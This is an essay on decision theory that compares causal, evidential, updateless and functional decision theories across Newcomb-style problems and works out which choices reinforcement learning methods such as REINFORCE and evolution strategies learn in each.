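In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, while smoking itself is harmless. Suppose that avoiding cancer is worth 10, smoking is worth 5, and everyone with the lesion gets cancer. Half the population smokes, and 90% of smokers and 10% of abstainers have the lesion, so half the population has it. Abstainers average 9 and smokers average 6, the same as one-boxers and two-boxers facing a predictor with 90% accuracy.

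Now suppose a learner chooses whether to smoke, and half of its training rounds involve the lesion, whatever its parameters are.

| | Newcomb's problem, 90% accuracy | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Average of past one-boxers or abstainers | 9 | 9 |
| Average of past two-boxers or smokers | 6 | 6 |
| Return from always one-boxing or abstaining | 9 | 5 |
| Return from always two-boxing or smoking | 6 | 10 |

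The predictor term is zero in the smoking lesion problem because changing the policy doesn't change who has the lesion. The exact gradient, the sampled policy gradient and ES all favour smoking, as causal decision theory (CDT) does. An evidential agent abstains if it relies on the population averages.

Conditioning on policies instead of actions doesn't remove the disagreement if the lesion influences which policy a person adopts. Adopting "always smoke" would then be evidence of the lesion, and if the same 90% figure held for policies, EDT would value this policy at 6 although its J is 10. A defender of the tickle argument would reply that the lesion influences the choice by making people like cigarettes. Once the agent knows how much it likes smoking, its choice gives no further evidence of the lesion, so EDT recommends smoking too.

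### Learning from logged data

A program that learns only from a log of other people's choices can't distinguish the two problems in the table. In both, the first action leads 9 to 6 in the log. Choosing that action is right if the correlation in the log will hold for the program's own policy, and wrong if the correlation comes from a trait that the program's policy doesn't affect.

Correlations in medical records can be similarly misleading. HAART, a combination of drugs for HIV, is a standard example in forum debates about EDT. Patients on the drugs may die more often than others because doctors prescribe them to the sickest. Suppose doctors treat 80 of 100 very ill patients, whose death rates are 50% with treatment and 70% without, and 20 of 100 healthier patients, whose death rates are 5% with treatment and 10% without. Then 41 of the 100 treated patients die, compared with 22 of the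 100 untreated. Yet treating everyone would reduce the overall death rate from 31.5% to 27.5%.

Critics of EDT argue that an agent following it would base its choice on P(death | treatment) and so withhold the drugs. Defenders reply that an evidential agent conditions on everything it knows, including that it isn't choosing for the doctors' reasons, so the treated patients in the log are the wrong comparison group. The critics answer that finding the right group takes causal assumptions, and that a theory that relies on them is no longer evidential. The defenders are right that EDT doesn't require agents to use crude averages, but the critics' point matters for learning algorithms, which often have only those averages to learn from.

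If the log includes how ill each patient was, a learner can compare treated and untreated patients who were equally ill. Without that information, collecting more records of the same kind won't correct the averages. A learner that assigns treatments at random avoids the problem, because its assignments don't depend on how ill the patients are.

Logs of an expert's choices can also mislead a learner that can't see what the expert saw. Suppose that in each round one of two buttons, chosen at random, gives a reward of 10 and the other gives nothing. The expert can see which button has the reward and always presses it, so every logged press of either button earned 10. A learner that can't see where the reward is will expect 10 from either button and receive 5 on average.

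### XOR blackmail

In XOR blackmail, the best policy differs from what EDT recommends after an observation. A house may have termites, which would cost its owner $1,000,000. An honest blackmailer who can predict the owner perfectly sends a letter demanding $1,000 in exactly two cases: there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner won't pay. (XOR is the logical operation "one or the other but not both".)

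Once the letter has arrived, paying is conclusive evidence that the house has no termites, and refusing is conclusive evidence that it has them. An evidential owner therefore expects to lose $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses, so she pays. A causal owner refuses, because paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites.

If termites are present with probability 0.01 and the owner would pay with probability p, the expected return is

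J = −$10,000 − $990 × p.

Always refusing is best. It doesn't prevent termites, but the owner never pays, and the letter comes in only 1% of rounds. An owner who always pays receives it in 99% of rounds. The exact gradient and ES therefore favour refusing, as does EDT applied to policies before any letter arrives. ES would learn this slowly, because the random cost of termites makes the difference in return hard to detect. When an owner who always pays is compared with one who always refuses, it takes about 20,000 pairs of rounds for the average difference to become as large as its standard error.

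REINFORCE learns to pay if the owner draws an action only when a letter arrives and the blackmailer foresees the draw. In rounds with a letter, payers always lose $1,000 and refusers always lose $1,000,000. Rounds in which a willingness to refuse kept the letter away contain no action, so refusing gets no credit for them. Without a baseline, the sampled gradient per unit of p is

0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = +$9,010,

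while the exact gradient is −$990. If the owner instead draws its response at the start of every round and the learner scores that draw even when no letter comes, the sampled gradient is also −$990.

The result also changes if the blackmailer bases the prediction on a separate run of a copy. The owner's own draw then gives no evidence about termites, so REINFORCE and an evidential owner who knows p both favour refusing.

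### Is model-free learning evidential?

Forum writers disagree about which decision theory is followed by model-free methods, which learn from rewards without building a model of the environment. In one exchange, a participant held that such methods learn the evidential policy in most or all situations. The other called reinforcement learning causal in form, because it treats the agent's actions as having no earlier causes, but still expected a learner to one-box in a repeated Newcomb's problem because one-boxing pays more. This participant later said that the learner would one-box if the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, but would two-box if the predictor analyses the source code and ignores those choices.

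These positions conflict less than they appear to. As shown earlier, a learner that compares the average rewards of actions takes one box if the predictor foresees each sampled action, as EDT recommends, and both boxes if the predictor knows only the probabilities, as CDT recommends. An evidential agent that knew its own action probabilities would choose as the learner does in each case. For single decisions, then, the learner can be called "evidential" if the term includes this self-knowledge.

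The source of the reward also matters. Oesterheld models an agent whose overseer scores each action by estimating the utility U achieved. If the overseer sees enough of the outcome that knowing the action would tell it nothing more about U, the agent's own decision theory determines the agent's behaviour. If the overseer sees only the action, the way it estimates utility determines the agent's behaviour.

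Part of the proof uses the law of total expectation. If O is what the overseer observes, an evidential agent that expects to receive E[U | O, a] values action a at

E[E[U | O, a] | a] = E[U | a].

The agent can't expect the overseer's extra information to move the estimate in a particular direction. Oesterheld covers only single decisions and leaves open which decision theory describes current algorithms.

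An overseer who accepts CDT and sees only the action can't teach the agent to take both boxes by rewarding it with the best estimate of what it achieved. Causal theorists agree that, once the agent has acted, this estimate is the ordinary conditional expectation. Rewarding the agent with it teaches the agent to take one box, as in the earlier example with rewards of 9 and 6. To teach the agent to take both, the overseer must assume the same chance of a full box after either action. If that chance is one half, the rewards are 5 for taking one box and 10 for taking both, although the overseer believes that the agent has earned 9 or 6.

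## When does it agree with updateless decision theory?

In XOR blackmail, an evidential agent that has received the letter pays, although always refusing has a higher expected return, J. This is because J also includes the episodes in which no letter came. Updateless decision theory (UDT) includes them too, since it recommends the policy that looks best before any observation. Maximizing J leads to the same choices as UDT if each kind of episode is as common in training as the agent's prior beliefs imply. The usual sampled policy gradients don't maximize J, and in three standard test cases they learn the opposite choice.

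### Choosing before observing

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) imagines an AI with source code S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. The AI treats the world as a program that runs S, perhaps several times and perhaps inside a predictor. For each possible Y, it works out how that program would run if S returned Y on input X. If several programs might be the real world, it weights them by their prior probabilities. It then returns the Y with the highest expected utility.

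Wei Dai's AI never updates its probabilities over possible worlds. A Bayesian agent that observes X discards every world in which X doesn't occur. The AI keeps those worlds in the calculation because its answer to X can matter there too, for example if a predictor works out how it would have answered.

This first version chooses an output for one input at a time. Wei Dai published a correction in February 2010, prompted by a game. In the game, two copies of an agent receive different inputs and must choose different outputs, and considering each input separately doesn't settle which copy should choose which output. In the corrected version, the agent finds the best complete mapping from inputs to outputs, then gives the output it assigns to its own input. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the theory in this form.

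In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give a full account of functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent assumes that every accurate prediction of its choice changes with the choice. They compare the agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other will too, although neither affects the other. Their main formula compares single actions, but they say in a footnote that they prefer a version that compares whole policies. That version leads to the same choices as UDT in the problems below.

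The match with expected return is easy to write down. Let e stand for everything in an episode that doesn't depend on the policy, such as a coin toss. Let P(e) be its probability and U(e, π) the average return of policy π in such an episode after any predictor has responded. UDT selects the policy with the highest value of

Σ P(e) U(e, π).

If P(e) is also the frequency of e in training, this sum equals J. An observation affects which action the policy takes, but it doesn't change the weight of any episode.

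In an ordinary Markov decision process, updating makes no difference to the best policy, because what the agent would do after an observation affects only what happens after it. The agent can therefore ignore the other branches. When a predictor reads the policy, what the agent would do after one observation can also affect what happens in other branches.

### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a predictor, Omega, that tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. According to LessWrong, once the agent learns that the coin landed tails, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) both recommend refusing to pay, although before the toss both would have recommended agreeing to pay.

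Let r be the probability that the agent pays when asked, and suppose Omega's prediction is a separate draw from the same policy. The expected return is

J = 0.5 × $10,000 × r − 0.5 × $100 × r = $4,950 × r.

Always paying is therefore the best policy. The gradient per unit of r comes from both sides of the coin:

| | Tails | Heads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action term | −$50 | $0 | −$50 |
| Predictor term | $0 | +$5,000 | +$5,000 |
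| Exact gradient | −$50 | +$5,000 | +$4,950 |

Evolution strategies (ES) learn to pay because perturbed policies with a higher r collect the $10,000 more often. REINFORCE learns to refuse because paying loses $100 on tails and refusing loses nothing, while on heads the agent makes no decision that could get credit for the $10,000. Unlike in Newcomb's problem, letting Omega foresee the agent's random draws doesn't teach REINFORCE to pay, because the agent draws nothing on heads.

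As in Newcomb's problem, the learner can recover the missing term by treating the prediction as a second action of its own. When the coin lands heads, Omega could run a copy of the agent and tell it that the coin landed tails. The agent would then receive $10,000 each time the copy pays, which adds $5,000 to the sampled gradient.

*In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (Taylor, 2016) covers problems in which the predictor's simulation is part of the environment. It proves that every action the best policy uses is also best according to causal decision theory (CDT), provided the agent allows for the possibility that it is the simulation and weights each possibility by how often it occurs. This weighting is called the self-indication assumption (SIA). In counterfactual mugging, when Omega asks an agent for $100, the agent is equally likely to be the real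 agent on tails or the copy on heads. Paying is therefore equally likely to lose $100 or cause a gain of $10,000, so CDT recommends paying.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

In a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take it to the city only if she predicts that it will pay her $1,000 on arrival. Yudkowsky and Soares assign survival a value of $1,000,000. Once in the city, the agent gains nothing by paying, so CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the money.

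Let r be the probability that the agent pays in the city. If the driver predicts by running a copy once, the probability of rescue is also r. With L for the value of rescue and c for the payment, the expected return is

J = r × (L − cr) = Lr − cr².

The slope of J is L − 2cr, so J rises until r = 1 if rescue is worth at least twice the payment. Here rescue is worth 1,000 times the $1,000 payment. If it were worth only $1,500, the best policy would be to pay 75% of the time. That policy returns $562.50 on average, compared with $500 for always paying, because the agent sometimes gets the ride and keeps its money.

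The sampled gradient is −cr, because an agent that has reached the city always does $1,000 better by refusing. The table shows a learner that starts at r = 0.9 and takes average REINFORCE steps, with a learning rate of 1 and amounts in thousands of dollars. Both gradients are taken with respect to r.

| r | Sampled gradient | Exact gradient | J | Updates since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
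| 0.9 | −$900 | +$998,200 | $899,190 | – |
| 0.5 | −$500 | +$999,000 | $499,750 | about 18 |
| 0.1 | −$100 | +$999,800 | $99,990 | about 70 |
| 0.01 | −$10 | +$999,980 | $10,000 | about 5,100 |

The learner gives up almost $890,000 per episode to avoid a payment of $1,000. It also learns more and more slowly, because an agent that stays in the desert makes no decision and so learns nothing from the episode. The few episodes in which the driver rescues it still reinforce refusing.

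### Transparent Newcomb

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor puts in the million if it expects the agent to take one box on seeing the million. MacDermott and colleagues explain why the prediction must be about how the agent responds to a particular observation. If the predictor had to forecast the action the agent actually takes, an agent that one-boxed only when the million was missing would make any forecast wrong.

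The policy now contains two probabilities of one-boxing: f when the second box is full and e when it is empty. If the predictor runs a copy that sees a full box, the expected return is

J = f × [$1,000,000 + $1,000 × (1 − f)] + (1 − f) × $1,000 × (1 − e).

When the box is empty, the agent should take the thousand, so the best e is 0. The formula then becomes

J = $1,000 + $1,000,000 × f − $1,000 × f².

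This is the hitchhiker's expected return plus $1,000. The calculation supports Yudkowsky and Soares, who consider leaving the $1,000 behind equivalent to paying the driver. They find it odd that some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes, and suggest the reason may be that cheating a rescuer seems immoral.

The exact gradient and ES lead to one-boxing on a full box, but the sampled gradient for f is −$1,000 × f, which leads to two-boxing. With the usual prizes of 10 and 5, the exact slope is 10 − 10f, so always one-boxing (f = 1) is still best, though the slope falls to zero there.

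When the box is empty, both gradients favour taking the thousand, at a rate of $1,000 × (1 − f) per unit of e. This rate falls to zero as f approaches 1 because the learner stops seeing empty boxes. Suppose the learner starts with f and e both at 0.5 and follows the exact gradient in small steps. By the time f reaches 0.999, e has fallen only to about 0.4995. The policy is then almost optimal, but training has barely changed what it does when the box is empty.

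If the predictor sometimes makes mistakes, both branches keep occurring in training. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that if the predictor is right 99% of the time, the best policy earns $990,010 on average, while a causal or evidential agent earns $11,000. The best policy gets $10 of its average from taking the thousand when the predictor has wrongly left the second box empty. That is a small amount, but in another problem a wrong choice in the rare branch could do much more harm.

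If the predictor is perfect and foresees the agent's random draw, the agent never sees a full box on a round when it takes both. Demski (2019), in *CDT=EDT=UDT*, points out that a learner's beliefs about taking both when the box is full can therefore remain arbitrary, and that its initial beliefs can determine which choice it settles on.

For a policy-gradient learner, the result depends on whether it subtracts a baseline from the reward. Without a baseline, every full box reinforces one-boxing, because the reward is positive. But PPO usually subtracts an estimate of the average reward in the current state. That average is $1,000,000 whenever the box is full, so the difference is zero and f doesn't change. Subtracting a baseline normally leaves the average update unchanged, but here the predictor has selected which of the agent's draws are used for learning.

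### Where the agreement ends

The learner's "prior" is whatever mixture of episodes it trains on. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* invented No-mega, which gives $10,000 to agents that would refuse to pay Omega. If a share q of episodes involves No-mega and the rest involve Omega, then

J = (1 − q) × $4,950 × r + q × $10,000 × (1 − r).

Paying is best only if q is below about 0.33. An updateless agent would use its own prior for q, while a learner responds to the actual share in training. If training included only tails episodes, even the exact gradient would favour refusing.

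Nesov also specified that the deal happens only once. His agent pays $100 and gets nothing in return, whereas a learner that pays on tails collects $10,000 in other episodes. Training therefore rewards paying in a repeated version of the problem. Whether the learner would also pay in a single new case depends on how its behaviour generalizes.

Agreement also depends on the policy class. If a network one-boxes with the same probability p whether the box is full or empty, its expected return in transparent Newcomb is $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p), as in the original problem with an opaque box. Such a network can learn to one-box, but only by also leaving the $1,000 when the box is empty.

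Even with a flexible policy, learning in small steps may not find the best one. Taylor notes that a policy can pass the causal test without having the highest expected return. In a game like Wei Dai's, suppose two copies see the numbers 1 and 2. They earn 10 if the first chooses A and the second B, 6 if they do the reverse, and nothing if they match. UDT in its corrected form picks the mapping that earns 10. A learner that starts with the first copy choosing A with probability 0.2 and the second choosing A with probability 0.8 moves to the mapping that earns 6, even if it follows the exact gradient.

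The trained policy need not reason in an updateless way. In counterfactual mugging, the training algorithm weighs heads against tails, while the policy it produces may simply pay whenever someone asks for $100. The infra-Bayesian agent built by Aryal and colleagues does more of this weighing itself. When an observation rules out a branch, the agent adds that branch's value to its evaluation as a fixed amount. In counterfactual mugging after tails, it would value paying at 0.5 × (−$100) + $5,000 = $4,950 and refusing at $0, the same as before the toss.

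A language model's statements about decision theory are a poor guide to how it chooses. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT as the correct theory in 100 of 100 answers. After learning to defect, Kimi K2.6 called cooperation with a twin irrational in 18 of 20 answers, up from none. But it never said that LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that game, although most of the forum's users favour cooperation.

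### Intervening on the policy

MacDermott and colleagues describe these differences with causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Their graph for Newcomb's problem has separate nodes for the agent's decision, D, and its decision rule, D̃. The rule affects both the decision and the prediction, which together determine the payoff, U. An intervention, written "do", sets a node from outside and cuts the arrows leading into it.

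CDT evaluates E[U | do(D = d), observations]. Setting the decision D cuts its link to the rule, so the prediction stays the same and two-boxing has the higher expected utility. Updateless CDT, as MacDermott and colleagues call it, instead evaluates E[U | do(D̃ = π)]. Setting the rule D̃ also changes the prediction, so one-boxing has the higher expected utility. The agent must also stop conditioning on its observations. If it chose a rule after conditioning on a full box, the prediction would already be fixed, and two-boxing would again look better.

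Training sets the parameters from outside, so J(θ) is the expected payoff under an intervention on D̃. Maximizing it means choosing a policy by causal reasoning. ES estimates this intervention's effect by randomly assigning policies and measuring their returns, while the sampled policy gradient estimates the effect of changing D.

In a comment on *Some work on connecting UDT and Reinforcement Learning* (IAFF-User-111, 2015), Paul Christiano wrote that telling EDT or UDT from CDT requires considering what the choice of policy reveals beyond the causal effects of following it. When a training algorithm chooses the policy, the choice normally reveals nothing more, as noted earlier.

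Updateless CDT and FDT differ on prisoner's dilemmas between copies. The first four rows of the table give MacDermott and colleagues' verdicts. The last three apply the earlier calculations, assuming that the predictor and the copy draw separately from their policies.

| | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb, full box | Prisoner's dilemma against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
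| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Sampled policy gradient | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Exact gradient, copy shares the learner's parameters | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Exact gradient, copy's parameters stay fixed | One box | One box | Defect |

In the graph for updateless CDT, a physical change to one agent's policy doesn't affect its twin, so defecting is better. FDT treats both policies as results of the same computation, so changing its output changes both. The exact gradient depends on whether an update physically changes both copies. Similarly, ES learns to cooperate when copies share a perturbation and to defect when they don't. An FDT agent would cooperate with an identical twin in either case.

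An FDT agent therefore needs to know what would change if a computation had a different result. Yudkowsky and Soares say that working this out from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) avoids the problem by conditioning a Bayesian model on the agent's action, so that the action is evidence about what similar agents will do. This can produce cooperation between twins, but it isn't enough to make an agent updateless, because an evidential agent that has seen the coin land tails still refuses to pay.

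## Does the success of one-boxing policies show that one-boxing is rational?

Evolution strategies (ES) and natural selection can both favour one-boxing. Some writers take results of this kind as evidence about what a rational player would do. Their argument has three premises:

1. Policies that one-box earn more on average than policies that two-box.
2. A process that selects for earnings therefore selects one-boxing policies.
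3. A choice is rational if a process that selects for earnings would select a policy that makes it.

The claim about earnings is true whenever the predictor responds reliably enough to the policy. The claim about selection holds for ES, and for Albert and Heiner's populations when predictors can see types. It fails for REINFORCE, which learns to two-box even though it also selects on reward. Philosophers mostly dispute the step from selection to rationality, and they have argued about an older version of it since the 1970s.

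### Why aren't two-boxers rich?

In the older version of the argument, one-boxers taunt two-boxers by asking why, if they are so smart, they leave with $1,000 while one-boxers leave with $1 million. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis quotes the answer of Gibbard and Harper, who also defend two-boxing, that if a good predictor richly rewards predicted irrationality, then "irrationality will be richly rewarded". Lewis adds that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because it was already missing when they chose. He calls one-boxers "pre-rewarded" to make clear that the choice itself doesn't bring the money.

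Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, points out that the predictor rewards predicted one-boxing, whatever reasoning leads to it. Two-boxers consider one-boxing irrational, but the predictor doesn't reward it for being irrational.

Lewis also concluded that one-boxers don't have to accept his answer. Suppose the predictor announces that it will put the million in the box only for people it expects to choose irrationally by the standards of evidential decision theory (EDT). If EDT favoured two-boxing, the predictor would reward one-boxing. One-boxing would then be strong evidence of a million, so EDT would favour one-boxing, which is a contradiction. The same contradiction arises if EDT favours one-boxing, and a tie is impossible too. An evidential agent therefore can't expect irrationality, as EDT defines it, to make anyone rich, and Lewis called the result a standoff.

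The two sides compare different groups of players. The table shows 100 one-boxers and 100 two-boxers facing a predictor that is right 90% of the time.

| | Full box | Empty box | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 90 get $1,000,000 | 10 get $0 | $900,000 |
| Two-boxers | 10 get $1,001,000 | 90 get $1,000 | $101,000 |

One-boxers have the higher average payoff, but two-boxers get $1,000 more whether the box is full or empty. In *Why ain'cha rich?*, a blog post that borrows Lewis's title, Schwarz argues that two players face the same choice only if everything outside their control is the same, including the contents of the box. He compares the one-boxers' high average to the wealth of people who fly first class, whose being rich is no reason to buy a first-class ticket.

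The HIV records discussed earlier had the same structure, since treated patients died more often overall but less often at each level of illness. The important difference is that a more reliable habit of one-boxing changes how many boxes are full, while treating more patients doesn't change how many were very ill to begin with.

Schwarz admits he has no neutral justification for comparing only players with the same box. He thinks Arif Ahmed has none for grouping players by what they know when they choose. Schwarz concludes that arguments from riches always beg the question. *Richness and rationality* likewise defends the view that the argument does not settle the debate about causal decision theory (CDT).

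The argument from riches also causes trouble for EDT. Gibbard and Harper used the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where evidential agents end up as poor as causal ones. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) describes a case by Frank Arntzenius in which evidential agents end up poorer. The Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the player whether the bet will win. An evidential agent always backs the Red Sox, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 if the bet will win, and losing $1 is better than losing $2 if it won't. Over ten games, the evidential agent can expect to lose $7, while a causal agent backs the Yankees and can expect to gain $7.

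### Binding oneself in advance

Causalists agree that one-boxing can be the better plan. If the player learns about the game before the prediction, committing to one-box causes the predictor to fill the box, so CDT favours committing. CDT favours two-boxing only after the prediction.

In 2004, Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne studied commitments of this kind, which they called binding. In one of their examples, which Meacham retells, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. The first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the next 1/4, and so on. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden, which is worth −10 to her. Taking any single piece makes her better off whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could irrevocably bind herself at the start to take only the first 100 pieces,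 she would get nearly all the apple and stay in Eden. Arntzenius and his co-authors conclude that Eve's choices are rational and that she suffers only because she can't bind herself.

Meacham generalises this defence into the principle that a bad result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. This answers the transparent-boxes objection to EDT, because an evidential agent would bind itself to one-boxing before looking. The principle only partly defends CDT. If the predictor made its forecast before the player was born, no commitment by the player can affect what is in the box, so even a causal agent that can bind itself takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

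Meacham rejects the principle anyway. He argues that a problem that lets the agent bind itself is a different problem, and that doing well there doesn't excuse doing badly in the original. He describes an alternative, cohesive decision theory, under which an agent follows the complete strategy that looks best given its initial beliefs. Such an agent does what it would have bound itself to do, without needing to bind itself.

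Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, defend one-boxing with a different appeal to time. They argue that a rational person's intentions stay coherent from one moment to the next, and compare this to a golf swing, which needs a follow-through to be effective. The argument applies better to a player who formed an intention before the prediction than to one who first hears of the game when the boxes are on the table.

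### What training shows about each choice

ES compares whole policies, so its results are evidence about which policy to choose before the prediction, when CDT also favours one-boxing. REINFORCE compares actions, so its results are evidence about which act to choose after the prediction, when CDT favours two-boxing. CDT and ES also agree on two-boxing if the predictor reads only the unperturbed program.

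A causalist can therefore accept all these results. They show which policy or act earns more under given conditions, but not whether the standard of rationality applies to the policy or the act.

A trained agent's one-boxing doesn't settle whether one-boxing is rational. Schwarz argues in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that a player who is bound to one-box makes no decision when the boxes appear and merely carries out a plan. The same could be said of a simple network whose parameters make one-boxing almost certain, since the training algorithm already compared the options. A language model that reasons at length before answering is harder to classify, because training shapes the reasoning as well as the answer.

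### Greene's success-first theory

Greene defends the step from one-boxing's success to its rationality by treating decision theory as an experimental science. He follows the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people to name heads or tails, with a prize if a partner in another room named the same side. Answering at random succeeds half the time, but most people say heads, so they match more often. Schelling held that the best rule people can find is a rational rule, whatever its justification.

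In Greene's thought experiments, the experimenter varies one thing and records the average payoff. The agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited computing power, so that ignorance and slow thinking don't affect the result. Which choice succeeds in Newcomb's problem depends on what the experimenter varies, and each experiment resembles a learning method.

| What varies | Prediction | Choice with the higher average | Similar learner |
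|---|---|---|---|
| The act | Held fixed | Two boxes | REINFORCE, when the predictor can't foresee the draw |
| The act | Free to match the act | One box | REINFORCE, when the predictor foresees the draw |
| The decision theory | Responds to the theory | One box | ES, when the predictor reads each perturbed policy |

Greene's account explains why ES and REINFORCE disagree although both select on reward. It also exposes a gap in the original argument, because "what selection for success would favour" is undefined until we specify what varies, and no experiment can settle what should vary. Greene argues that decision theories should vary because, among agents with equal goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, it would be odd if the most rational did worse. A causalist can reply that the players' luck was unequal, since one found a full box and the other an empty one.

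Greene also requires the experiment to start when the agent can adopt a decision theory. If the prediction came before the agent was born, Greene says, the experiment tests an "agent generator" and provides no evidence about the agent's own rationality. A training algorithm is arguably such a generator. The success of ES would then show that ES is a good way to produce agents for Newcomb's problem, which is a weaker claim than that one-boxing is rational.

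Turning the success of one-boxing policies into a rule for individual agents is also difficult. The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed that agents should carry out their earlier resolutions, but a player with no warning of the prediction has made none, so his rule recommends two-boxing. Greene finds a different problem in the causal version of Meacham's theory. The theory judges strategies by beliefs that ignore all evidence, including the date, which leave open whether the player is living before or after the prediction. One-boxing is the better strategy only if the probability of living before the prediction exceeds 0.001, the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger, and Greene sees no clear way to determine that probability.

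### Schwarz's criticism of functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares recommend functional decision theory (FDT) partly because agents that follow it do better. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, replies that whether they do better depends on how one measures success. Suppose a blackmailer who is very good at predicting people demands $1 to keep a ruinous secret. Under FDT, the victim should refuse, because people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice insane, because the victim is already being blackmailed and paying $1 is far better than ruin.

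The best reply is to count how often each kind of agent is blackmailed. Suppose paying costs $1 and ruin costs $1,000,000, and the blackmailer approaches everyone it expects to pay but misjudges a share e of both payers and refusers. Payers then lose $1 × (1 − e) on average, and refusers lose $1,000,000 × e. Refusing is the better policy only if e is below about one in a million, so the advice Schwarz finds insane is good policy only when refusers almost never have to act on it. If the blackmailer made more mistakes than that, an agent that compared whole policies would pay.

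In reply to a commenter, Schwarz grants that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. He prefers to compare theories across many decision problems without regard to how the agents came to face them, and by that test causal agents generally do better. He adds that he can't prove his test is the right one.

He also doubts that FDT agents would do better in every environment. In a problem he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts the million in the opaque box only for people who would two-box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the new problem, so habitual one-boxers get $1,000 and habitual two-boxers get $1,001,000.

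Defenders of FDT might call this unfair. Greene excludes environments that reward or punish agents for the theory they use, and compares them to a drug trial in which someone poisons every patient who gets the drug. This exclusion would answer *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, which imagines a demon who tortures anyone above a minimum level of rationality, but it doesn't cover Newcomb's Revenge, where the demon responds to a predicted act. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's stricter condition, the outcome may depend only on what the agent does or would do in the problem at hand. Schwarz objects that this condition is tailored to FDT, and that in the original Newcomb's problem the payoff also depends on a box outside the player's control.

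One commenter answered more practically that people often reward those they judge trustworthy, while vengeful demons are rare. For a learner, the outcome depends on the mix of problems. With prizes of 10 and 5, habitual one-boxers earn 10 in Newcomb's problem and 5 in the Revenge, while habitual two-boxers earn 5 and 15. ES therefore learns to one-box in Newcomb's problem only if fewer than a third of the episodes are Revenge problems. With Nozick's amounts, the limit is just under half.

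In another of Schwarz's cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he would probably not exist, so FDT tells him to have them. Schwarz finds this absurd because the son's choice can't affect his father's. If father and son were programs with shared parameters, the calculation would be the same as for Parfit's hitchhiker, and the exact gradient would favour having children if existing were worth at least twice as much as avoiding the misery. If the father's parameters were fixed, the gradient would favour having no children.

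Schwarz suggests that evolution could have produced cooperation without FDT, by giving different desires to agents who follow causal decision theory. A prisoner who cares as much about her twin's sentence as her own has reason to stay silent, and a proud blackmail victim may prefer ruin to paying. Such desires, like team rewards for REINFORCE, produce cooperation but not one-boxing. Schwarz accepts this because he thinks Newcomb's problem hardly ever arises in the real world.

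### What each side must concede

One-boxers who appeal to success must concede that anyone already facing the boxes would get $1,000 more by taking both. They need a further argument that rationality applies to policies. A training result can't provide that argument, because some training methods select policies and others select acts. Those who accept EDT must also explain why success matters in Newcomb's problem but not in the transparent version or the bets on the Yankees.

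Two-boxers must concede that their loss is foreseeable and that CDT itself favours becoming a one-boxer before the prediction is made. Brian Skyrms called a decision rule self-recommending if an agent following it would choose the same rule for future problems. CDT fails that test before a Newcomb prediction, and an engineer who follows CDT would build an agent for such problems that takes one box. Two-boxers can still hold that this agent would choose irrationally once the boxes were in place, but they can't support this by citing its earnings.
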